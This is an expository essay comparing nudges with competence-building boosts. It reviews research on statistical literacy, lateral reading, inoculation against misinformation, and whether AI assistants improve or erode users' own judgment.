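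Koralus would let communities of truth-seekers develop the questions and let users choose which communities to join. This distributes the power more widely, but a user who joined a community that distrusted medicine would get its questions about the pill. Koralus also wants these assistants to be private and highly personalised, which would make it hard for outsiders to notice bad questions. Koralus finds the same problem in tailored nudges, although user control would make it less serious here.

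Questions may not improve judgment, since those that Ghosh and colleagues tested did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Some users will just want the figures. If an assistant keeps asking them questions instead, it is withholding information for the sake of their reasoning, and the objections to filtering apply again.

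## What counts as a boost

A boost is an intervention that builds or strengthens a competence, which the person can then use as they wish. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff developed the idea as an alternative to nudging. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2016) described boost policies as expanding people's competences to help them reach their own objectives, without assuming much about what those objectives are. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) defined boosts as interventions that target competences instead of immediate behaviour. They added that people must be able to see what a boost is for, so that they can decline it if they don't share its aim. The current definition, from *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025), is much the same: boosts improve people's competences to make informed choices that fit their own goals, preferences and desires.

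The competence a boost builds can be narrow, such as keeping accounts, or broad, such as understanding statistics. A boost can teach people something, change their environment, or both. Changing the environment includes changing how information is presented. Epistemic nudges also work this way, so some interventions are hard to classify.

### Two views of human error

Nudging and boosting grew out of rival research programmes. Both start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people have to make decisions with limited time, information and computing power.

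The heuristics-and-biases programme, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s, studies how people's judgments depart from logic and probability theory. One puzzle asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Researchers in this programme often compare such errors to visual illusions, which persist even when people know about them. If errors are this hard to correct, it makes sense to work around them or exploit them, as nudges do.

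The simple heuristics programme, which Gigerenzer helped to found, holds that mental shortcuts often do as well as more complicated methods if people use them in the right environment. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig give the example of a doctors' checklist of at most four yes-or-no questions. It matched two statistical models at detecting depressed mood, though the models used almost five times as much information. On this view, many errors arise because information reaches people in a form that doesn't suit how they think, so better presentation or training can correct them. Gigerenzer (1991) went further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, arguing that most so-called errors in reasoning about probability do not violate probability theory at all.

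The two programmes disagree partly because they rely on different kinds of experiment. Herzog and Hertwig point out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s often gave participants practice and feedback, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Later experiments on biases mostly used written scenarios without practice or feedback. Both sets of results could be correct if people do badly at first and improve with practice.

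Boosting also doesn't depend on the simple heuristics programme being right about everything. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that supporters of boosting need to agree only that people's thinking and motivation can change and are worth developing. Someone who thinks people have many biases can still support training that reduces those biases.

### Seven differences

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges from boosts on seven dimensions. They compare nudges that do not inform people, such as defaults, with boosts that are meant to last.

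| Dimension | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Behaviour | Competence |
| Research behind it | Heuristics and biases | Several programmes, including simple heuristics |
| Causal pathway | Changes the choice architecture to make use of biases or inertia | Improves skills, knowledge, decision tools or the environment |
| View of the mind | A fast automatic system and a slow effortful one | Mental processes that people can develop |
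| Reversibility | Effect ends when the nudge does | Effect lasts after the boost ends |
| Ambition | Correct a serious mistake in one setting | Equip people with a skill, sometimes for many settings |
| Normative implications | May violate autonomy and transparency | Needs cooperation, so has to be transparent |

An epistemic nudge targets a belief instead of behaviour. For example, a developer might word a reply to reassure users about a pill, but would need to know that the pill is safe for them. If the developer uses a boost instead, such as teaching users how to read risk figures, they need to know only that this skill will help users, who can then draw their own conclusions.

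Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use retirement saving to illustrate the causal pathways. In a programme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. People find it easier to give up money they do not have yet, and inertia then keeps them in the programme. Of the employees who said they could not afford a pay cut, 79 per cent joined. They saved more, but the programme didn't aim to teach them anything about saving.

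A savings boost might instead teach simple rules, such as dividing money equally among the available investments. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff invented this boost for comparison and do not claim it would increase savings more than the nudge. But there is some evidence that simple rules help. *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2019) describes an experiment in the Dominican Republic in which trainers taught small-business owners to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to leave an IOU whenever they moved money between them. These owners became more likely to keep accounts and calculate their monthly revenues, while a standard accounting course made no significant difference.

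Boosts differ ethically from nudges because people have to pay attention to learn a rule, whereas they can stay with a default without noticing it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff conclude that boosts are more transparent than nudges and more respectful of autonomy, though philosophers dispute how much the distinction matters morally. Boosts may also make a designer's mistakes easier to correct. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig argue that people who learn a bad rule can in principle notice that it fails and complain, whereas people who are unaware of a nudge cannot.

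The need for cooperation is also a weakness, because a boost works only for people who can learn the skill and are motivated to use it. Ahlstrom-Vij's overconfident reasoners, who see why others need help but not why they need it themselves, will probably decline a boost.

### Short-term and long-term boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff use examples from Bayesian reasoning, which means correctly revising a probability given new evidence, to explain how long boosts last. Suppose 1 per cent of the women in a screening programme have a disease. The test detects 90 per cent of cases, but also gives a positive result to 9 per cent of the women without the disease. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have the disease?

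Both doctors and the public tend to do badly on problems in this form. The formula that solves them, Bayes's theorem, divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The same problem is much easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and only 9 of them have the disease.

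Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. Someone would get them by observing 1,000 women and sorting them into groups, so they already reflect how rare the disease is. Other whole numbers may not. For example, 90 of every 100 women with the disease test positive, as do 9 of every 100 without it, but both figures are per 100 women, even though the group without the disease is 99 times as large. Someone who simply combined them would wrongly conclude that 90 of every 99 positive results are correct.

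Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig report that medical students did much better on realistic diagnostic problems when they saw natural frequencies instead of probabilities, even without training. Presenting natural frequencies is a short-term boost because it improves people's judgment only in that context. A woman who understands her screening result from a leaflet that uses natural frequencies may not understand the next leaflet if it uses percentages.

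A long-term boost would teach people to convert percentages into counts themselves. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of a patient who has a fever, chills and skin lesions. At this clinic, 10 per cent of walk-in patients have sepsis. These symptoms appear in 80 per cent of patients with sepsis and 10 per cent of those without. Someone who has learned the method imagines 100 patients, 10 with sepsis and 90 without. Eight of the 10 have the symptoms, as do 9 of the 90. So 8 of the 17 patients with these symptoms have sepsis, or 47 per cent.

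In a 2001 experiment, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught this method with a computer tutorial that took less than two hours. When they tested people again 15 weeks later, performance had not dropped. They taught other participants to put the probabilities into Bayes's theorem. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, these participants were as good at applying what they had learned to new kinds of problem, but their improvement was smaller at first and less stable.

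Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* describes a similar result. Experimenters taught 113 students to use either the theorem or one of three methods based on frequencies. All the groups did equally well immediately afterwards, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others.

### The reversibility test

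Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer a rule for telling nudges from boosts among effective interventions that use neither money nor regulation. If a policymaker removes the intervention, everything else stays the same, and behaviour returns to what it was before, the intervention is "likely to be a nudge". If the behaviour persists, it is "more likely to be a boost". *Kompetenzen mit „Boosts“ stärken*, a German article by Herzog and Hertwig, leaves out "likely" and treats the result as decisive. The cautious version is better because the test can fail in several ways.

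Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out that a nudge can form a habit if people encounter it often enough. Customers who have used a rearranged cafeteria for years may go on taking salad after the manager moves the brownies back. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that the nudge has then had a boosting "side effect" and has turned into a boost. This seems too generous, because a lasting habit is a competence only if people can adapt it to their own purposes. Customers who take salad out of habit may know no more about food than before, and may be no better at choosing a meal if a doctor changes their diet.

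The test can also miss a competence that people have but don't use. Someone may remember how to convert percentages into counts but not bother. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff allow for some of these cases, since they expect behaviour to persist only if it fits the person's values.

Another problem is that beliefs can easily outlast whatever caused them. Users who read a reassuring reply and conclude that a pill is safe may still think so a month later, after forgetting the reply. On a simple reading of the test, the reply would be a boost, and so would a filter that left a lasting impression. To test for a competence, researchers have to give people a new problem and see whether they handle it better than people who never had the intervention.

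### Educative nudges

Short-term boosts fail the reversibility test, since their benefit ends when the helpful presentation does. This makes them hard to distinguish from what Sunstein calls educative nudges, which inform people or prompt them to think. His examples include warnings, reminders and nutrition labels. The accuracy prompts that Pennycook and Rand tested also fit this description.

In response to Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig's distinction, Sunstein wrote that "some of the best nudges are boosts". Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff agree that educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap, because both fix a problem in one setting and require a little motivation and skill from the people they help. But they stress that boosting has a wider aim. No government controls how every drug company, doctor and patient group presents statistics, so people also need to cope with figures that have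 no official explanatory label.

Sunstein's remark is therefore right about the counts on a screening leaflet, which are both a short-term boost and an educative nudge. It doesn't fit the computer tutorial, because a nudge, by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, has to be an aspect of the choice architecture. The tutorial changes what people can do with any leaflet and leaves the leaflets as they are.

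Information can also steer people without helping them understand. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe a study in which people read about a cancer test. When they read that it would reduce their chance of dying from the cancer by around a third, 80 per cent said they would probably have it, compared with only 53 per cent when they read that it would reduce the chance from around 3 in 1,000 to around 2 in 1,000. Both statements are true, but someone who wanted more people to take the test would choose the first.

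Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig prefer the second version because it helps people understand the benefit, whatever they then decide. Whether a presentation is a short-term boost therefore depends on how many people understand the figures, not on how many take the test. The study measured only people's intentions, so it shows that the wording influenced those intentions but not which version people understood better.

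### Types of boost and the evidence for them

Herzog and Hertwig's review covers boosts for understanding risks, managing money, making decisions under uncertainty, dealing with the digital world, controlling one's motivation and staying healthy. Some are short-term, such as fact boxes, which list the benefits and harms of a treatment in absolute numbers. Others teach a procedure, such as lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to check other sources about whoever is behind it.

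The review also includes self-nudges, changes that people make to their own choice architecture to steer themselves. For example, an app called one sec makes people wait a few seconds before opening any app they have chosen to use less. After six weeks, its users opened those apps 57 per cent less often. The boost is learning how to set up such barriers, so the right test is whether people still set them up when nobody is teaching or reminding them. The app itself looks like a nudge by the reversibility test, because users might return to their old habits if they deleted it.

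A lasting change in behaviour does not always show that a boost has built a skill. In one trial, some patients with chronic pain used an interactive simulation of the harms of opioids, and others saw a fact box. Nine months later, those who had used the simulation were more likely to have reduced or stopped their opioid use. The simulation may have made them better at judging risks, or just convinced them that opioids were dangerous. Asking patients about the risks of another drug could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

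*Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) argues for a shift toward boosts as a response to global challenges. But Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that very few studies have measured the long-term effects of boosts and that few have shown effects outside the laboratory. Many studies show only that people can learn a skill, not that they go on to use it. Herzog and Hertwig recommend that researchers compare boosts and nudges in the same trials and measure competence as well as behaviour.

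### Testing the replies about the pill

Herzog and Hertwig cite the British pill scare as a case where a short-term boost would have helped, and suggest that the authorities should have given the absolute risks. The assistant's plain answer gives them, so it already counts as a short-term boost. The German article adds the rule that would make a long-term boost, which is to ask for the absolute risks whenever someone mentions a relative risk.

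Developers could test this rule by dividing users into three groups. The first gets the nudged reply, the second gets the plain answer, and the third gets the plain answer and the rule. A month later, all of them see a post, without the assistant, saying that another medicine triples the risk of a stroke. If 20% of users in each of the first two groups ask how many people have strokes without the medicine, and 60% in the third group do, the rule has worked as a long-term boost. If only 20% of the third group ask, it has not, even if all of them could recite the rule on the day they learned it.

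An assistant could display the rule "Ask for the absolute risks" under every alarming post. Users might then ask for those risks more often, but if they stopped when the rule was no longer displayed, it would have been only an educative nudge. The same rule would count as a boost if users could still apply it without seeing it.

Following the rule could also falsely reassure the user with the inherited condition, whose own risk is much higher. She could ask for the absolute risks and be told "1 in 7,000 and 2 in 7,000". She would need to learn to ask for the absolute risks for people like her.

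## Lateral reading and media-literacy training

People who read laterally leave an unfamiliar web page almost at once to check who is behind it, while people who read vertically stay on the page and judge it by its content and appearance. Unlike most boosts, training in lateral reading has had several trials in ordinary classrooms.

### One unfamiliar website

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, asked professional fact checkers to evaluate an article on the website minimumwage.com. The article argued that if the United States raised wages to Danish levels, food would cost more and there would be fewer jobs. It linked to the New York Times, and the site's "About" page named its parent organisation, the Employment Policies Institute, as a sponsor of nonpartisan research. One fact checker went through these steps:

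1. She looked at the article for six seconds, opened the "About" page and found the institute's name.
2. She opened the institute's own website in a new tab, read its description of itself and called it "profoundly not helpful".
3. About half a minute after starting, she searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, which described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm.
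4. The entry quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office. She followed the citation to a radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm this.
5. After a little over two minutes, she went back to the article and concluded that it was advancing an agenda.

The firm, Berman and Company, lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Neither website mentioned the firm, so even a careful reader who stayed on those sites could not have found the connection. The owner of a page controls its logo, references and stated aims, but has much less control over what other people publish about it.

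### Fact checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew gave the same tasks to 10 fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred, and broke away from the Academy in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. In its article, the College advised schools not to treat any group of students as particularly at risk, although research shows that gay students are more likely to be bullied.

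| Result | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for evaluating the College (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score for evaluating minimumwage.com (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to find the institute behind minimumwage.com | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Every fact checker considered the Academy more reliable, while 60 per cent of the students chose the College. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article, and several trusted it more because of them. But four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two news blogs and an advocacy group. Historians routinely ask who wrote a document and why, but most didn't do this effectively with a website.

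The comparison doesn't show that lateral reading alone explains the difference, because fact checkers do this work every day and may have other advantages. Wineburg and McGrew also chose websites that obscured who was behind them. For minimumwage.com, they scored people by how much they discovered about the site's backers and did not ask whether the article was right about Denmark.

An unreliable source can publish something true. Suppose the post about the contraceptive pill came from a site that a rival manufacturer paid for. Lateral reading would reveal a good reason to distrust the site, but the risk of blood clots would still have doubled. Lateral reading helps people decide how far to trust a source, but they should also check the claim itself when they can.

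### Classroom and online training

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six lessons of about an hour each, spread over three months, in high school government classes. The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that the trained students' scores doubled, but only to half the available points.

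A larger Canadian study, *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), looked at how long the skill lasts in 2,278 school students who took a course called CTRL-F. Before the course, students liked the idea of some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. CIVIX, which runs the course, reports on its page *The Evidence* that students read laterally 11 per cent of the time before the course and 59 per cent a week after it. These figures have no control group, but Brodsky and colleagues also compared 316 of the students with 287 who had not taken the course and found that the trained students read laterally more.

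Of the students who took CTRL-F, 994 took another test later, and they had kept their gains. CIVIX puts the delay at six weeks. The training therefore counts as a boost by the reversibility criterion, because its effect lasted after the training ended. But a test reminds students to check, so the result doesn't show how often they check websites at home.

Training can also work without live teaching. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) found in *Lateral reading* that college students read laterally more often after lessons they could take in their own time in an online course.

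*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training in how to judge sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations. For the 14 studies of lateral reading it was 0.55, meaning the average trained person did better than about 71% of untrained people. Results varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Lateral reading's advantage over other kinds of training was also uncertain, and would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

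Across all the kinds of training, the effect on how people searched was 0.51 standard deviations, but the effect on how they judged credibility was only 0.29. People seem to learn the procedure more easily than they learn to reach better conclusions with it.

Even these averages may be too high because of publication bias. Fendt and colleagues consider serious bias unlikely, and correcting for it lowered their overall estimate only from 0.42 to 0.36. But about 51 per cent of the results they collected were statistically significant, while one of their checks implies that only about 16 per cent would be if researchers had published everything.

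Longer courses in lateral reading worked better, with each additional 100 minutes adding about 0.1 standard deviations. Fendt and colleagues also cite a successful course that took only 15 minutes, but they did not analyse how long the effects lasted. *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (Democratic Erosion, 2024), a review of evidence from the Global South on media-literacy training more generally, concluded that neither short nor intensive programmes reliably produced lasting improvements.

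A trial in the Indian state of Bihar has since given a more hopeful result. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues) tested a four-month course on health misinformation with 13,500 students in 583 villages. Four months after the course ended, the students were still better at telling true claims from false ones. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the improvement extended to political claims, which the course had not been about. One of the researchers told Rediff (*India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social*, 2025) that the students' parents had improved as well, and gave much of the credit to hands-on activities, including one in which a student played a parent sharing misinformation and another had to correct them. But the course also taught facts about health and tried to change social norms, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from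 skill in checking sources.

### Inoculation and general scepticism

Inoculation means teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques before they meet them. The name comes from vaccines, because a weak dose of manipulation is supposed to help people resist it later. A short video might show how a speaker uses a fake expert, or how a frightening story can distract from weak evidence. People can use this training without leaving the page, so it could help with claims too new for anyone to have checked.

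But people also use these techniques to make true claims. A doctor who warns that an infection could kill a patient is appealing to both authority and fear. If people learn to treat such appeals as signs of falsehood, they will believe fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones, becoming more sceptical in general without getting better at telling the two apart.

To tell whether training improves discrimination between true and false claims or only makes people more sceptical, researchers can measure how often someone rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Lowering every rating equally does not improve this measure. Guo and colleagues report that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this kind of analysis to earlier studies of inoculation games and found more scepticism but no better discrimination.

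Guo and colleagues also cite more favourable results, including a 2026 meta-analysis that found gains in discrimination and a trial in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt. So inoculation can improve discernment, but not dependably. General scepticism would be a harmful side effect, because people already doubt true news more than they believe false news.

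### A playbook of persuasion

Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this side effect by teaching persuasion strategies along with a reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood. They began with 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024, in 51 languages. A language model listed the tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted these into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of claims. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear tended to appear together.

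These figures describe misinformation, but they don't show how to recognise it. An appeal to authority is a sign of falsehood only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones. Fact checkers had rated 4.3 per cent of the claims in the collection true, and they seldom check ordinary true claims. If 65 per cent of true claims also appealed to authority, noticing the appeal would not help a reader tell true claims from false ones.

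In July 2026, the team randomly assigned 749 US adults to one of five groups. One group got no briefing, one got an accuracy prompt, and one got only the reminder. A fourth learned about the 13 groups of strategies and practised spotting them in three claims. The fifth got the full briefing, which combined this training with the reminder. Everyone then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones on a scale from 1 to 7. A language model had written all the false claims.

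Average discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false claims, was 0.23 points higher with the full briefing than with no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a secondary measure, the probability of ranking a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 per cent, which was just significant before any correction for the number of tests.

The briefing helped more with unfamiliar topics. It widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.42 points (plausible range 0.03 to 0.80) on topics participants said they had known little about, but by an estimated 0.04 points on familiar ones. The small improvement came from lower belief in false claims. The briefing did not make people generally sceptical, since average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, between 5.08 and 5.09.

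There are reasons to be cautious even about the gain on unfamiliar topics. Participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have affected those ratings. About 15 per cent of people in the two groups that learned strategies dropped out, compared with 8 per cent in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more motivated. When fully briefed participants explained their ratings of false claims, only 4.1 per cent of their explanations named a strategy from the briefing, compared with 1.3 per cent among participants who had no briefing. The team tested people only once, straight after the briefing, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts, as the effect of a long-term boost should.

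The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models the team tested, which rated claims as simulated US adults. When it was given only the strategies, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims fell from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because it rated true claims lower and false claims no lower. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96. A developer who gives an assistant only a list of manipulation techniques might therefore make it worse at judging claims.

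The playbook can also help people who spread misinformation. When the team used it to generate false claims, simulated readers found them slightly more believable, but briefing those readers more than offset the increase. The team has withheld the briefings from the public because of this risk.

### Why searching online can backfire

Many campaigns tell people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on this advice. Participants judged popular news articles, and professional fact checkers rated the same articles. In most of the experiments, participants judged the articles within two or three days of publication. The table shows how searching changed the share of ratings that called an article true, in percentage points.

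| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

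Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6 per cent of people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly rated one true changed in the other direction.

But searching also tended to raise belief in true articles, whereas general scepticism would lower it. The differences between the two effects, shown in the last column, suggest that discernment may even have improved slightly in the two experiments that compared searchers with non-searchers. The harm to discernment is clearest when people searched after giving an initial answer. The fact checkers often disagreed, and when Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles with clearer agreement, the effect on belief in those articles was no longer significant in two of the first four experiments.

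In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people searched for and found. People whose results included many unreliable sites believed false articles more than people who had not searched, while those who saw only very reliable sites did not. The wording of the search seemed to matter. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77 per cent of searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. For an article about an "engineered famine", 63 per cent of searches with that phrase returned an unreliable source, but none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Few reputable outlets use the phrase, so a search for it mostly finds sites repeating the same story. Researchers call such gaps in reliable coverage data voids.

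Trained lateral readers usually begin by searching for the organisation behind a story instead of the story itself. The publisher may have existed for years when the story is only a day old, so independent sources are more likely to have written about the publisher. Lateral readers also practise click restraint, which means looking through the search results before choosing one, as the fact checker did when she skipped the first four.

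Searching for information about a source can also fail if people do it badly. One historian in Wineburg and McGrew's study searched for "minimum wage.com" without adding a word such as "funding", and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading its website.

Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that courses such as the one Wineburg and colleagues tested teach much more than searching. Their results therefore count against simply advising people to search, not against training. Researchers could compare the two directly by giving trained and untrained people the same new articles. These should include true stories from unreliable outlets, because searching increased belief in such stories by 8 to 23 percentage points, and a reader who judged only the outlet might wrongly reject them.

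Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online, possibly because reliable pages about the videos' claims were easier to find.

### When an assistant has already merged the sources

A user who asks an assistant whether the post about the pill is true gets one answer instead of a page of results. The assistant may have searched the web, chosen five sources and combined them, so it has already done the steps that require a lateral reader's judgment. If it searched for the post's headline, it could have found the same unreliable sites as Aslett and colleagues' participants. The user would see only a fluent summary, without the odd names and repeated phrases that might have made them suspicious.

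People seem to check information less when they get it from a chatbot. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who looked for information with ChatGPT and with Google. ChatGPT users checked the accuracy of what they had found only seven times in total. Google users more often considered who had published a page, and one described choosing a result from the US National Institutes of Health because it was reputable. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly found that people who saw plain answers from a language model often opened none of the links.

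Looking up an AI assistant's reputation would not help users much. Lateral reading works because knowing who is behind a website helps readers judge its articles. A user who learns which company made an assistant, and that it is usually accurate, still can't tell whether its answer about a particular pill is wrong.

Users therefore have to apply lateral reading to the sources of an assistant's answer. They need to know which source supports the claim that matters, who is behind that source, and whether anyone independent agrees. Five citations may be no better than one if all five pages repeat the same press release. Asking a second assistant is a weak check because it may have found the same press release.

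An assistant can still make lateral reading faster. If a user asks who funds minimumwage.com, it might name Berman and Company in seconds and link to the evidence. A user who opens the link is using the assistant much as the fact checker used SourceWatch, to find a source quickly and then check it. A user who accepts the name without opening the link leaves the checking to the assistant and will be no better at it next time.

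### Teaching the skill in a conversation

An assistant could also teach lateral reading when the user has a reason to practise it. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes an assistant that demonstrates lateral reading and click restraint to people using a search engine, so that they can check claims themselves. The classroom lessons are another possible template, and Wineburg and colleagues have published a sample lesson plan.

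Suppose the post about the pill appears on the website of an organisation called the Hormone Safety Institute. The assistant first gives the plain answer, with both absolute risks, because the user asked for it. It then offers a short exercise. If the user accepts, it asks what makes the website look trustworthy. The user mentions the site's medical references, and the assistant explains that anyone can add references to a page.

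Next, the assistant asks the user to open a new tab, search for the institute's name in quotation marks with the word "funding", and read the results before clicking. The user has to run the search themselves, because otherwise they would only be practising how to ask the assistant. The user then reports which result they chose and why, and the assistant comments on the choice.

The user might discover that a rival manufacturer funds the institute. The assistant then asks whether this makes the claim about blood clots false. This question works like the reminder in Guo and colleagues' briefing. The user looks up the drug regulator's figures and sees that the risk did double. NARST's *Science Education for the Internet Age*, a guide for science teachers, recommends checking a source for conflicts of interest, relevant expertise and agreement with the scientific consensus. The user has now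 made the first of these checks and started on the third.

One exercise is probably not enough, since longer courses worked better. When the user next asks about an unfamiliar website, the assistant could offer another exercise that asks only what they would check first, and it could give less help each time. Developers could later test users on new websites without the assistant, as long as the test included trustworthy websites. If untrained users reject 50% of misleading websites and 10% of trustworthy ones, while trained users reject 80% and 40%, the training has taught them to distrust websites in general, because both rates have risen by 30 percentage points.

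## Whether an AI assistant can leave users more competent

An exercise in lateral reading is a boost only if the user can later check an unfamiliar website alone. Progress during the exercise is weak evidence of this, because people usually do better while an assistant is helping them. A user who judges 6 of 10 posts correctly alone and 9 of 10 with an assistant may drop back to 6 without it. The reversibility test therefore has to measure how well people judge new posts without help.

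### A month of persuasive dialogues

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with news in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. Their 67 participants from the US and UK took part in three sessions, two weeks apart, each with three steps.

1. Participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, without help. Each item was a headline with an image, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes.
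2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search. The team instructed it to persuade people whose first judgment was wrong, by answering their reasoning with evidence, and to reinforce the judgment of people who were right, but did not design it to teach.

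The assistant persuaded people whose first judgment was wrong to change it in 81 per cent of conversations, and accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But by week four, accuracy on the new items in the third step was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Nearly all of the fall came from people mistaking fake items for real ones. If people had only become more trusting, they should also have recognised more of the real items, but their accuracy on those barely changed.

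The first step of each later session is a better test of what people had learned, and of whether the fall lasted, because they had then been without the chatbot for two weeks. The fall of 15.3 points comes from a test they took straight after talking to the chatbot, near the end of a 40-minute session, when they may have been tired or still used to having help. At the first step in week four, accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. So there is no sign that the dialogues built a skill, but it is uncertain whether they did lasting damage.

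The experiment also had no control group doing the same task for a month without the chatbot. If such a group had also fallen by 15 points, perhaps because people got bored or the later items were harder, the chatbot would have done no harm. If it had improved by 5 points with practice, the harm would have been about 20 points. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need this comparison to explain the decline.

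Before the experiment, the team removed the six news items that the chatbot had misjudged. Relying on the chatbot was therefore a sensible way to get the right answer, and the experiment can't show how people would have handled its mistakes.

Many participants thought they had learned something. Eighteen of the 67 started out sceptical of the AI and grew more confident in it, including one who said in week four that it had taught them to cross-reference credible sources. Another participant said they had been "fairly passive" because the chatbot had checked the sources for them. Participants as a group had not become more accurate, so developers can't rely on users' own accounts to find out whether an assistant builds competence.

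The chatbot sometimes asked questions instead of arguing, and Rani and colleagues looked at whether this helped. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1) and better on new ones afterwards (0.29), as one would expect if questions make people do more of the work themselves. But guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before they talked to the chatbot, so it may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. The team also examined 21 strategies, so one or two could easily have looked effective by chance. Koralus's Socratic assistant would need better support, from an experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that argues.

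### Hints instead of answers

A chatbot instructed to persuade unsurprisingly taught people little, but education researchers have tested assistants instructed to teach. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students one of two versions of GPT-4, or neither, while they practised mathematics. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the other used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, while the control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

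Students' practice grades were 48 per cent higher than the control group's with the ordinary version and 127 per cent higher with the hints. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version did 17 per cent worse than the control group. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to students using the AI as a "crutch" during practice.

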